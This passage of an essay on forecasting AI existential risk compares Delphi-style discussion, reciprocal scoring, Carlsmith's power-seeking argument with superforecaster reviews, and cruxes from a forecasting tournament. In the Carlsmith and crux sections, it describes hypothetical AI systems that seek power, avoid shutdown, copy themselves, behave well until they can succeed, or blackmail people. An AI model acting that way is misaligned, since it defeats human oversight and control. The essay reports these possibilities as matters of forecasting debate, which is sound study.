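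The largest corrections usually came from clearing up ambiguous wording. One participant changed an answer to the starfish question from 60 to 0.6 during the discussion, and the true figure was 0.14. Hemming and colleagues had no comparison group that revised without discussion, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) report that the protocol also performed well on geopolitical questions.

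### Evidence for each design choice

Private first estimates give organisers a baseline, but people may become attached to their first number. In the reef study, the median participant changed only three of 13 best estimates. Bolger and Wright argue in *Improving the Delphi process* (2011) that panellists give too little weight to other people's views, and that greater involvement and motivation reduce this bias.

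The case for anonymity rests mainly on comparisons between Delphi and ordinary meetings, but the two differ in other ways too. The reef study supports anonymity indirectly, because neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted people's accuracy on questions in their own field. Names and titles would therefore have been a poor guide to whom to believe. In a technical dispute about AI, though, it may help to know whether the person who says a training method will fail has ever trained a model. Organisers could hide names but show each person's background.

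Researchers have also compared written exchanges with spoken ones. In the nominal group technique, panellists talk between making private estimates. Of six comparisons with Delphi that Rowe and Wright cite, two favoured talking, one favoured writing and three found no notable difference. Talking lets panellists clear up misunderstandings at once, but it may give the most eloquent too much influence.

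The information people exchange seems to matter more. In an earlier experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some panellists the group's averages, gave others the reasons behind the estimates without the averages, and asked the rest to answer again with no feedback. The panellists who saw reasons changed their answers less than the others but improved the most. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, similarly found that adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles made answers more accurate, while telling people where they ranked in the group did not. If people can change their answers less after good feedback than after bad, small updates in the AI exercises do not by themselves mean that the discussion failed.

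There is less evidence for using a facilitator. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a textbook chapter, claims that an effective facilitator can "dramatically increase" the chance of success, but cites no experiment for this. The facilitator in the reef study noticed two ambiguous questions and asked the people with the highest and lowest estimates to explain themselves, which probably helped. But every group had the same facilitator, so we can't tell from the study how much.

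The effect of restating an opponent's case before answering it is also hard to judge from FRI's 2023 calls, because every pair was meant to do it, which left no pairs for comparison. Restating takes a few minutes and should catch misreadings, which caused some of the worst errors in the reef study, but people can still reject an argument they have restated perfectly.

Recording a written reason for each revision mainly helps analysts interpret the results. Without the reasons recorded in the 2023 study, for example, they could have concluded that the concerned group lowered its forecasts because the skeptics had persuaded it. People can misremember or invent their reasons, so organisers should ask for them as soon as a forecast changes. They should also ask participants who kept their forecasts what they thought of the other side's best argument.

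### When discussion helps

The Good Judgment Project's teams beat people working alone, but other experiments have found that social influence makes a crowd less accurate. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites Lorenz and colleagues (2011) as one example. In many of these experiments, participants saw other people's answers but could not discuss them.

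Discussion improves a group's average estimate only if it draws people toward better evidence. Suppose five people guess the height of the Eiffel Tower, which is 330 metres, and their guesses average 250. If they all move to 250, the average is still 80 metres too low, but the guesses now agree and look more trustworthy. If they follow one confident member who said 150, the average gets worse.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested the effect of discussion on 5,180 people at a public event. Each person first answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, spending 20 seconds on each. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on each answer, and afterward everyone answered all eight again alone. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first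 answers. On the four questions not discussed, a second attempt reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so most of the gain came from the discussion.

Members of each group ended up closer together, as critics of discussion would expect, but the groups moved further apart. The groups therefore made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out when the researchers averaged the groups' answers. One or two group answers were no better than the initial answers of five or ten individuals. In a later laboratory version, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement, followed by deferring to whoever sounded most confident.

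These results suggest that discussion helps most when people form their own view first, exchange reasons as well as numbers, and work in small groups that stay separate until someone averages their answers. Group size may matter most when people share a bias. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites research in which small groups were more likely than large ones to reach the truth. In the last stage of FRI's 2022 tournament, teams read each other's forecasts, which let them borrow good arguments but made their errors less independent.

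The gains from discussion also depend on whether group members can recognise a better answer when they hear it. Someone who remembers that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as an 80-storey building can say so in a sentence, and the others can check the arithmetic. An argument about whether AI will escape human control is much harder to check, so even a month of discussion would probably improve forecasts about 2100 less than the gains in these experiments suggest.

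### Deliberation among language models

Experiments with large language models can control how different the group members are. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (December 2025), Schneider and Schramm gave 202 yes-or-no questions to groups of three models. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and others contained three copies of one of these models. Each model made a forecast, read the whole group's forecasts and reasoning, and revised its forecast once.

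Schneider and Schramm took each group's median forecast and scored it by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, an 80% forecast scores 0.22 and a 50% forecast scores 0.69. In half the conditions, every model in a group received the same background information, and in the other half each model received a different part of it.

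| Group | Background information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided up | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Divided up | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The different models improved by about 4%, but the copies did not improve, probably because copies make similar mistakes, which are then repeated in the reasoning they receive from their peers. The evidence is modest. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without adjusting for the number, and their one significant result would narrowly miss the usual corrected threshold of 0.0125. The background information also did not improve the forecasts, so the experiment could not show whether the models gained by pooling facts.

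Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues later found the same pattern with three smaller models, which discussed each problem in short chat messages. Discussion made groups of different models more accurate at estimating the number of disks in a jar and at judging conference papers, but it did not help groups of copies. Different models also improved on 44 forecasts about the 2026 football World Cup, but the researchers did not test copies on those. In the jar task, seeing the others' numbers helped a little even without discussion, so exchanging numbers alone is not always harmful.

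This gives some support to mixing experts with forecasters, since the two groups presumably make different mistakes. It is weaker evidence about whether they will listen to each other, because language models, unlike people, have no reputation to protect when they revise a forecast.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

A forecaster who predicts next year's oil price can collect a prize next year, but a prize paid in 2100 gives participants little reason to make an effort now. At 3% interest, $100 paid in 78 years is worth about $10 today, and most participants would not live to receive it.

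Questions about extinction pose a further problem because forecasters can be paid only if humanity survives. Suppose FRI promised every forecaster $100 × (1 − Brier score) in 2100. If humanity survived, someone who had given extinction a probability of q would earn $100 × (1 − q²). That payment is highest when q is zero, so a forecaster who cared only about the money would report no risk at all, whatever they believed.

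In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed paying people to predict each other's forecasts. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into two teams that cannot communicate with each other, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Suppose the bonus is $50 minus 20 cents for every squared percentage point of error, and the other team's median is 10%. Someone who forecast 12% misses by two points and gets $50 − $0.20 × 4 = $49.20, while someone who forecast 20% gets $30. The organisers can pay as soon as both teams have finished.

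The method depends on what people expect of the other team. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without thinking, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and that careful work leads to 500 million, they have to do it too to win.

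Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If everyone expects everyone else to look for the truth, the truth is the natural answer to give. But any other obvious number would also work. Since FRI published its 2022 results, for example, a participant who wanted to match a team of superforecasters could look up 0.38%.

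To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. They randomly assigned people to three groups. In the first, the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100. In the second, the same prizes went to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the prizes went to people drawn at random.

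| How people could win | Number of people | Median error, standardised (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 |

People paid to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both did better than the control group. Matching did slightly worse than paying for accuracy on a second measure, which also scored how well people described their uncertainty. The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to work, at least when the panel they are matching is good at the task. The 17 superforecasters were the most accurate group on these questions, but nobody knows whether they would also be the most accurate on questions about 2100.

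In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how various policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They also shared a large error. In early August 2020, their combined median forecast for the year was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was just under 379,000. Agreement between independent teams is a good sign that both took the task seriously, but both may have relied on the same misleading evidence.

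The main objection is that the method pays for predicting opinion. If M is the other team's median and q is the forecast a person submits, the expected squared error is

(q − E[M])² + Var(M).

The bonus rule above does not use the person's own belief about the risk. Suppose an AI expert believes the risk is 20% but thinks the other team's median is equally likely to be 6% or 10%. Reporting 20% would earn the expert $20.40 on average, while reporting 8% would earn $49.20.

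Karger and colleagues expect little misreporting when everyone has a strong record, since each person should then think the other team will find the truth. But seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey after the COVID-19 study said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. The difference was only about 15% on average. The temptation to misreport would be much greater in the AI dispute, where each camp knows that the other disagrees.

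People also have less reason to use information that the other team may lack. If each member of a team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, a team of 50 has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing it. A team of 11, the size of each camp in 2023, has a 31% chance of missing it. The reward could therefore lead experts to leave out their specialised knowledge.

For a hybrid panel, the simplest remedy is to ask each participant for their own forecast and a prediction of what the other group will say. The organisers can pay for the accuracy of the prediction without giving anyone a reason to distort their own forecast. This doesn't reward effort on the forecast itself, but participants must at least learn how the other group thinks in order to predict its answers.

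### Paying for persuasion

FRI's 2022 prizes went to the explanations that teammates voted most useful, which gave experts a reason to share what they knew. A prize for accuracy alone may not do this, because if only the best forecaster wins, an expert who tells a rival about a promising result lowers their own chance of winning. Karger and colleagues had proposed scoring people both on their forecasts and on how well they judged how insightful others would find an explanation.

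People may vote for whatever is entertaining or agrees with them. Paying participants for each percentage point they move a teammate's forecast would be worse, because someone who frightened a teammate into going from 1% to 30% would earn the same whether or not the argument was sound. Karger and colleagues suggest having outside judges rate explanations for creativity, logic and factual accuracy, which makes popularity matter less but depends on the judges. FRI had no comparison group without persuasion prizes, so we can't tell from its tournament whether the prizes helped.

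On questions that resolve soon, organisers could pay persuaders for improving a teammate's Brier score. If an argument moves a teammate from 30% to 60% and the event happens, the score falls from 0.49 to 0.16, and the persuader earns a share of the 0.33 improvement. If the event does not happen, the score rises from 0.09 to 0.36, and the persuader loses money. This gives persuaders a reason to move teammates toward the probability they themselves believe and no further. The scheme cannot work for questions about 2100, so organisers would have to hope that people who argue honestly about next year also do so about the end of the century.

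### A worked example

Suppose a panel has to forecast whether a US government agency will legally order a company to withdraw an AI model by 31 December 2027. Maya and Tom are AI experts, and Ruth and Leo are superforecasters. The people, numbers and arguments are invented.

Each of them first records a private forecast, a written reason, and a guess at the median of the other pair's first forecasts. With two people, the median is the average. The moderator pays for the guesses using the same bonus rule as before, $50 minus 20 cents per squared percentage point of error.

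The moderator then shows everyone the four forecasts and the reasons for them, without names, and asks the people with the highest and lowest forecasts to restate each other's case. Ruth, at 5%, says Maya expects an agency to issue a binding order after a serious accident. Maya, at 40%, replies that she was mostly thinking of a company withdrawing a model voluntarily under political pressure. The moderator confirms that this would not count. Tom then describes a legal power that Ruth had not known about, and Leo looks up how rarely agencies have used similar powers in other industries.

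Each of the four makes a final private forecast and gives a reason. Maya cites her misreading, Ruth cites Tom's information, and Leo cites the historical record. Tom leaves his forecast unchanged because he already knew about both the law and the record.

| | Maya (expert) | Tom (expert) | Ruth (forecaster) | Leo (forecaster) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 40% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Guess at other pair's median | 15% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
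| Other pair's actual median | 7.5% | 7.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Bonus for the guess | $38.75 | $48.75 | $48.75 | $18.75 |
| Final forecast | 22% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Change, in percentage points | −18 | 0 | +4 | −2 |
| Brier score if no order, first forecast | 0.1600 | 0.0625 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| Brier score if no order, final forecast | 0.0484 | 0.0625 | 0.0081 | 0.0064 |
| Brier score if order, first forecast | 0.3600 | 0.5625 | 0.9025 | 0.8100 |
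| Brier score if order, final forecast | 0.6084 | 0.5625 | 0.8281 | 0.8464 |

The experts' median falls from 32.5% to 23.5%, and the forecasters' rises from 7.5% to 8.5%. The median of all four goes from 17.5% to 15.5%. The gap between the pairs narrows from 25 points to 15, but nine of those ten points come from Maya's correction. She has not changed her mind about AI or the government, and without the written reasons, her revision would have looked as if the forecasters had persuaded her.

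If no agency issues an order by the deadline, Ruth's final forecast scores worse than her first, and Tom would lose money under a persuasion bonus based on Brier scores, even though what he told her was true. If an agency does issue one, he earns a share of her improvement. The organisers would need many such questions to distinguish useful arguments from lucky ones.

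## Premise-by-premise reviews and joint statements

A panel that argues over several rounds needs moderators, a timetable and participants who stay to the end. Researchers have also tried two simpler formats for the dispute about AI. In one, superforecasters gave a probability for each step of an expert's argument. In the other, researchers with opposed views of AI's future wrote down what they agreed on.

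### Carlsmith's argument in six steps

The expert was Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he asked how likely AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 through seeking power that nobody meant them to have. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at skills such as science or persuasion, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

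1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. Incentives: people have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total (65%).
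5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: that loss drastically reduces how good the future can be (95%).

The chain multiplies to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5%. The running product is 21% after the third premise and 13.5% after the fourth, so Carlsmith gave roughly a one in seven chance to a trillion-dollar disaster of this kind. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

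Twelve outside reviewers assessed the same argument, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the alignment premise a probability of 0.1%. His rating of that premise shows where he disagreed, which his overall estimate alone would not. He still objects to much the same step, arguing in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) that the case for worry needs a strong version of the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power, and that none of the leading defences establishes that version.

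### The superforecasters' answers

In September 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, ten of whom were also AI experts, to forecast the premises of Carlsmith's argument about existential risk from power-seeking AI. They first answered alone, and most published a written review. The company then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge each other and where other superforecasters added forecasts. It reopened the questions for a last update in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) compares their medians with his own estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

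| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall forecast | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

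The superforecasters thought the first half of the argument was more likely to be true than Carlsmith did. Their final medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his figure. But they thought the systems described in those premises were less likely to do a trillion dollars of damage, so their implied chance of a trillion-dollar disaster was 10%, close to his 13.5%.

The dispute is mostly about what happens after that. Carlsmith thought there was a 40% chance that the failures would grow into permanent disempowerment, compared with the superforecasters' 5%. He thought a serious failure could lead to recalls, new laws and international bans, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power. But he worried that competition would push less cautious developers to keep deploying risky systems, and that some systems would behave well until they had a good chance of success.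 How societies respond to a visible disaster is partly a political question, on which AI experts have no obvious advantage over superforecasters.

The catastrophe premise is partly a moral question. The superforecasters' first answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, and someone who thinks AI systems might run the world well can accept every earlier premise and still give this one a low probability. If the final panel had used Carlsmith's 95% here, the product of its estimates would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%. A single question about existential catastrophe would have mixed this disagreement about values with the disagreement about what AI will do.

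The ten AI experts in the first round were no more worried than the others. The median overall forecast was below 0.5% in both groups. Ten people are a small sample, but the result counts slightly against the idea that superforecasters give low numbers only because they don't know the field.

Good Judgment also asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median forecasts were a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying these medians gives 2.4%, which is higher than the 1% for Carlsmith's scenario but covers a much longer period. The panel's 80% for the systems Carlsmith describes existing by 2070 is harder to reconcile with its 40% for AGI. Carlsmith points out that the definitions differ, but leaves open whether they differ enough to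 justify such a large gap.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters and gave no new number, because the written reviews had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He accepted that if higher numbers from the panel would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him less so. How much he should update depends on how surprising the result was. He thinks he would have expected lower numbers, which would justify a small update, but he had not written down a prediction.

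He also suggested that successful forecasters may be best at judging how much each consideration matters, which is hard to convey in a written argument. If he is right, an expert who updates only on the reviewers' stated reasons will learn too little from their forecasts.

### The trouble with multiplying

People hesitate to give extreme probabilities, so each added premise tends to lower the product of their estimates. Someone who gives every premise 50% gets 12.5% from three premises and 1.6% from six. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

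The problem gets worse if people forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate each new one. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each of three bad events has a 90% chance if the systems are hard to control and a 10% chance if they are easy. Each event on its own then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the first event is evidence that the systems are hard to control, so the second has an 82% chance if the first happens, and the third has an 89% chance if both do. The correct product is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

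Carlsmith had anticipated some of this and added a version with only three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and he thought even that was a little low. Their estimates remained far apart with the shorter list, so most of their disagreement was about AI itself.

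Soares also thought Carlsmith had split up the wrong claim. Carlsmith listed things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe, so each extra item lowers the estimated risk. If humanity instead needs several things to go right to survive, each extra item raises it. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without everything on such a list. He added that some claims do have many parts, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, and that leaving such a claim whole hides how unlikely it is. He proposed looking for a common cause behind several premises, such as general incompetence in society, and making it a separate premise.

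Some reviewers gave overall forecasts higher than the product of their answers on the six premises. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the first twelve reviewers, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44%, but put the overall risk at 65%. One superforecaster's answers multiply to 0.4%, but their overall forecast was 15%. Both may have been counting catastrophes that don't satisfy every premise, which Carlsmith acknowledges his product leaves out. About a dozen of the 21 superforecasters gave overall forecasts that roughly matched the product of their six answers, so those forecasts weren't an independent check on the method.

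The fallacy does not explain why the superforecasters gave a lower estimate than Carlsmith, because he multiplied probabilities for the same six premises. The difference between the product of their final medians (0.2%) and their overall median (1%) is not a clean measure of the fallacy either, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. If three people answer two premises with 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%, the medians multiply to 25%, but the median of their individual products is 9%. In the first round, the product of the superforecasters' medians was three times their overall median, rather than below it as in the final round.

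### A text that both sides signed

Kokotajlo and another of Carlsmith's reviewers, Eli Lifland, later published *AI 2027* with Thomas Larsen and others in April 2025. It describes a future in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. They expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

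In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a text about where they agreed, and his five coauthors revised it until it represented their views. They published it in Asterisk in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

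Much of it depends on "strong AGI", their term for AI that can do almost everything the best humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What all six accepted | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | It will probably not arrive before 2029. If companies deploy it within a decade, the world will not be normal. | Whether it is likely within a decade, and whether AI can reach it without slow feedback from the real world |
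| Benchmarks | By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat experts on every capability benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 reports. | How much this reveals about real work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. |
| Everyday tasks | At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably. | Whether developers will probably fix such failures within ten years or need much longer |
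| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
| AI that automates AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it. | Whether it would produce superintelligence or run into other bottlenecks |

They also agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and that its spread through the economy is generally good. They wanted independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, and opposed giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems. People in a long argument about the probability of extinction could easily overlook this agreement on policy.

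Some of the agreement is superficial. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that strong AGI within a decade would upend the world because they don't expect it that soon. Two people can also both sign a statement calling an event possible when one gives it a 20% chance and the other 90%.

The joint statement also leaves unclear who changed position. In the summer of 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. The pair had argued that safety concerns can delay adoption by decades, citing hospitals and courts that still mostly use simple statistical models to make predictions about people. Kokotajlo's group replied that the boldest adopters set the pace of adoption, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A few months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed that AI would spread through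 the economy fairly gradually until strong AGI was near. They may have changed their minds or found wording that suited both sides.

The two groups also disagree about what limits how fast AI can advance. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because developers had to keep each round of testing on real roads safe. Kokotajlo's group replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from how much data today's AI needs, and future AI may need less.

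A footnote contains the only changed forecasts. Since April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen from 2031 to 2033. The three attributed the changes to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, and did not mention their opponents' arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date for strong AGI, but acknowledged that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself.

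### Cost, updates and scoring

Open Philanthropy agreed to pay Good Judgment $231,000 for the review and the extra forecasts about AGI, or about $11,000 for each of the 21 original reviewers. The review format is not cheap, but it is simpler to organise because nobody has to pair opponents or moderate calls. The joint statement needed little more than a workshop, further conversations and several rounds of editing, although it took months and depended on Carlini being willing to draft it.

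The superforecasters' review recorded forecasts before and after discussion, but new people joined in between, so the fall in the median forecast for disempowerment from 13.5% to 5% reflects both changed minds and new participants. The signatories of the joint statement did not record forecasts before and after their talks, unlike the participants in the eight-week exchange between skeptics and concerned experts in 2023.

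Neither format produced many claims that can be scored. The *Alignment report reviewer questions* warned reviewers that some of the claims were "imprecisely operationalized", and Carlsmith agrees that his premises are too vague for a prediction market. The trillion-dollar threshold comes closest to a checkable event, though people could still argue over whether an AI system had been seeking power.

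The joint statement's predictions have much nearer dates. Its signatories expect that in early 2029 most people will still have jobs and AI will not be able to discover new science independently, and events could prove them wrong sooner. But a shared prediction gives both sides the same score, so it can't show whose view of AI is better. The signatories said they were working on measurements that would distinguish early between the futures the two sides expect. They could also have privately recorded a probability for each sentence before signing. If one side had put the chance of AI matching experts on all those benchmarks by 2028 at 40% and the other at 90%, the result would have favoured one of them, even though both had called it possible.

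## Why the participants moved so little

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the 2023 dispute between the skeptics and the concerned participants. The camps might have misunderstood each other, expected different events before 2030, expected different things over the longer term, or held different worldviews that went well beyond AI. Better discussion should help if the cause was misunderstanding, but even a perfect discussion might change little if the camps disagreed about something as distant as the 2080s.

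### Misunderstanding

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants in the 2022 tournament had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. If that was the problem, participants should have struggled to explain each other's arguments, and the longer, more focused exchange of 2023 should have narrowed their disagreement.

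At the end of the 2023 project, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants gave much of the skeptics' case: extinction would require many unprecedented things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. Skeptics could explain why the concerned group worried about fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and the incentives for developers to be careless.

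The match was good but not complete. Skeptics had argued that nobody has enough evidence to be confident that AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people. FRI's summary of the concerned group's answers has no separate entry for this argument, although it was one of the main points in dispute. The skeptics credited the concerned group with the argument that a small chance of something terrible justifies caution, which the group's own members made much less often. Someone can accept that argument completely and still leave their forecast at 0.1%. Some skeptics may have mistaken a claim about how likely catastrophe is for an argument for caution.

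FRI's own staff judged how similar the answers were. A stricter test would have asked skeptics to tell real skeptics' statements from imitations by concerned participants. FRI also did not ask participants during the project whether they felt understood, and some said unprompted that the other side had misread them or had its facts wrong. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were not.

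People can also recite an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. But a misunderstanding subtle enough to survive eight weeks of calls and written debate seems unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

### Expectations for 2030

If the camps disagreed mainly about what would happen in the next few years, they should agree much more once they assume that a particular event has happened. FRI asked participants about more than 30 possible events, most of them by 2030, and had each person forecast the chance of existential catastrophe if the event occurred. It then used that person's answers to calculate their implied forecast if the event did not occur.

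| Event by 2030 | Concerned median: if it happens / if not | Skeptics' median: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have studied it accept | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
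| The median superforecaster from 2022 puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

Not everyone answered every question, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single near-term crux could explain only about 5 to 10% of the disagreement. The question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown did the most to bring the camps together. It would be resolved using findings from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. The median pair of opponents on this question began 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would narrow their gap by an average of 1.2 points.

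A positive finding would narrow the gap by more than that average. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. This would close about 40% of the original gap on the log-odds scale. But the median skeptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, so it added little to the expected convergence.

The 5 to 10% figure applies to one question at a time. FRI did not ask what people would believe if several surprising things happened together, so a group of cruxes might explain much more. People may also picture different events when they read the same question. When asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system holding off a powerful government, while a skeptic may imagine a harmless case that technically meets the wording. Their existing opinions would then shape the answers that were supposed to explain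 those opinions.

Even when participants pictured the same event, they could disagree about what it meant. Ten of the 22 thought that a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Each camp contained people with both views, so this growth could occur without narrowing the disagreement between the camps.

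Political scientists have found that fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but hardly change people's attitudes. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), a preprint, suggests that the corrections may miss the beliefs on which those attitudes rest. A skeptic could likewise concede several points about AI and keep the same forecast because it had never depended on them. FRI searched for cruxes to find the beliefs that did matter, but six of its questions made no difference to the median person in either camp, including one about whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year.

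### The longer term

The camps agreed that powerful AI would probably exist by 2100, but Rosenberg and colleagues identify four disagreements about what would follow.

One disagreement was over how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant area. Skeptics expected delays from robotics and slow adoption, and thought AI would also need new conceptual breakthroughs. Concerned participants thought developers might get there by combining existing methods and adding computing power. They doubted that AI would need robots to act in the world, since it could bribe or blackmail people.

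The camps also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction. Skeptics argued that an AI could have almost any goal and that few goals require everyone's death. One pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants replied that an AI would not have to want people dead. It might use up resources people need, or see people as a threat to its control of those resources. It might also learn a safe goal in training and pursue a different one afterwards.

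The forecasts suggest that the size of the disagreement depended heavily on whether a human supplied the motive. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 600 times the skeptics', and their median for AI doing so unintentionally was 300 times as high (3% against 0.01%). For extinction caused by people misusing AI, the ratio was only 17 (0.5% against 0.03%). However, the concerned group may have given misuse a low probability partly because they expected AI to escape control first.

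Skeptics also doubted that even a hostile AI could kill everyone. They would become more worried if top superforecasters were confident that technology capable of extinction was coming. The concerned group's median forecast would not change, perhaps because its members already assumed that a sufficiently capable AI would find a way to cause extinction. This disagreement cannot be the main source of the dispute, though, because the two groups were also far apart on whether AI would kill 60% of humanity.

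The last disagreement was about how well society would respond. Skeptics expected people to notice the danger and build adequate safeguards, while concerned participants feared that competition would make developers reckless. Yet the concerned group gave a median probability of 80% that by 2030 the United States would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, compared with the skeptics' 10%. Neither group's median forecast of catastrophe depended on whether this happened. This suggests that they disagreed less about whether governments would act than about whether government action would be necessary or sufficient. These were ten-minute forecasts, however, and on another question about AI regulation the skeptics gave the higher probability, 50% against 36%.

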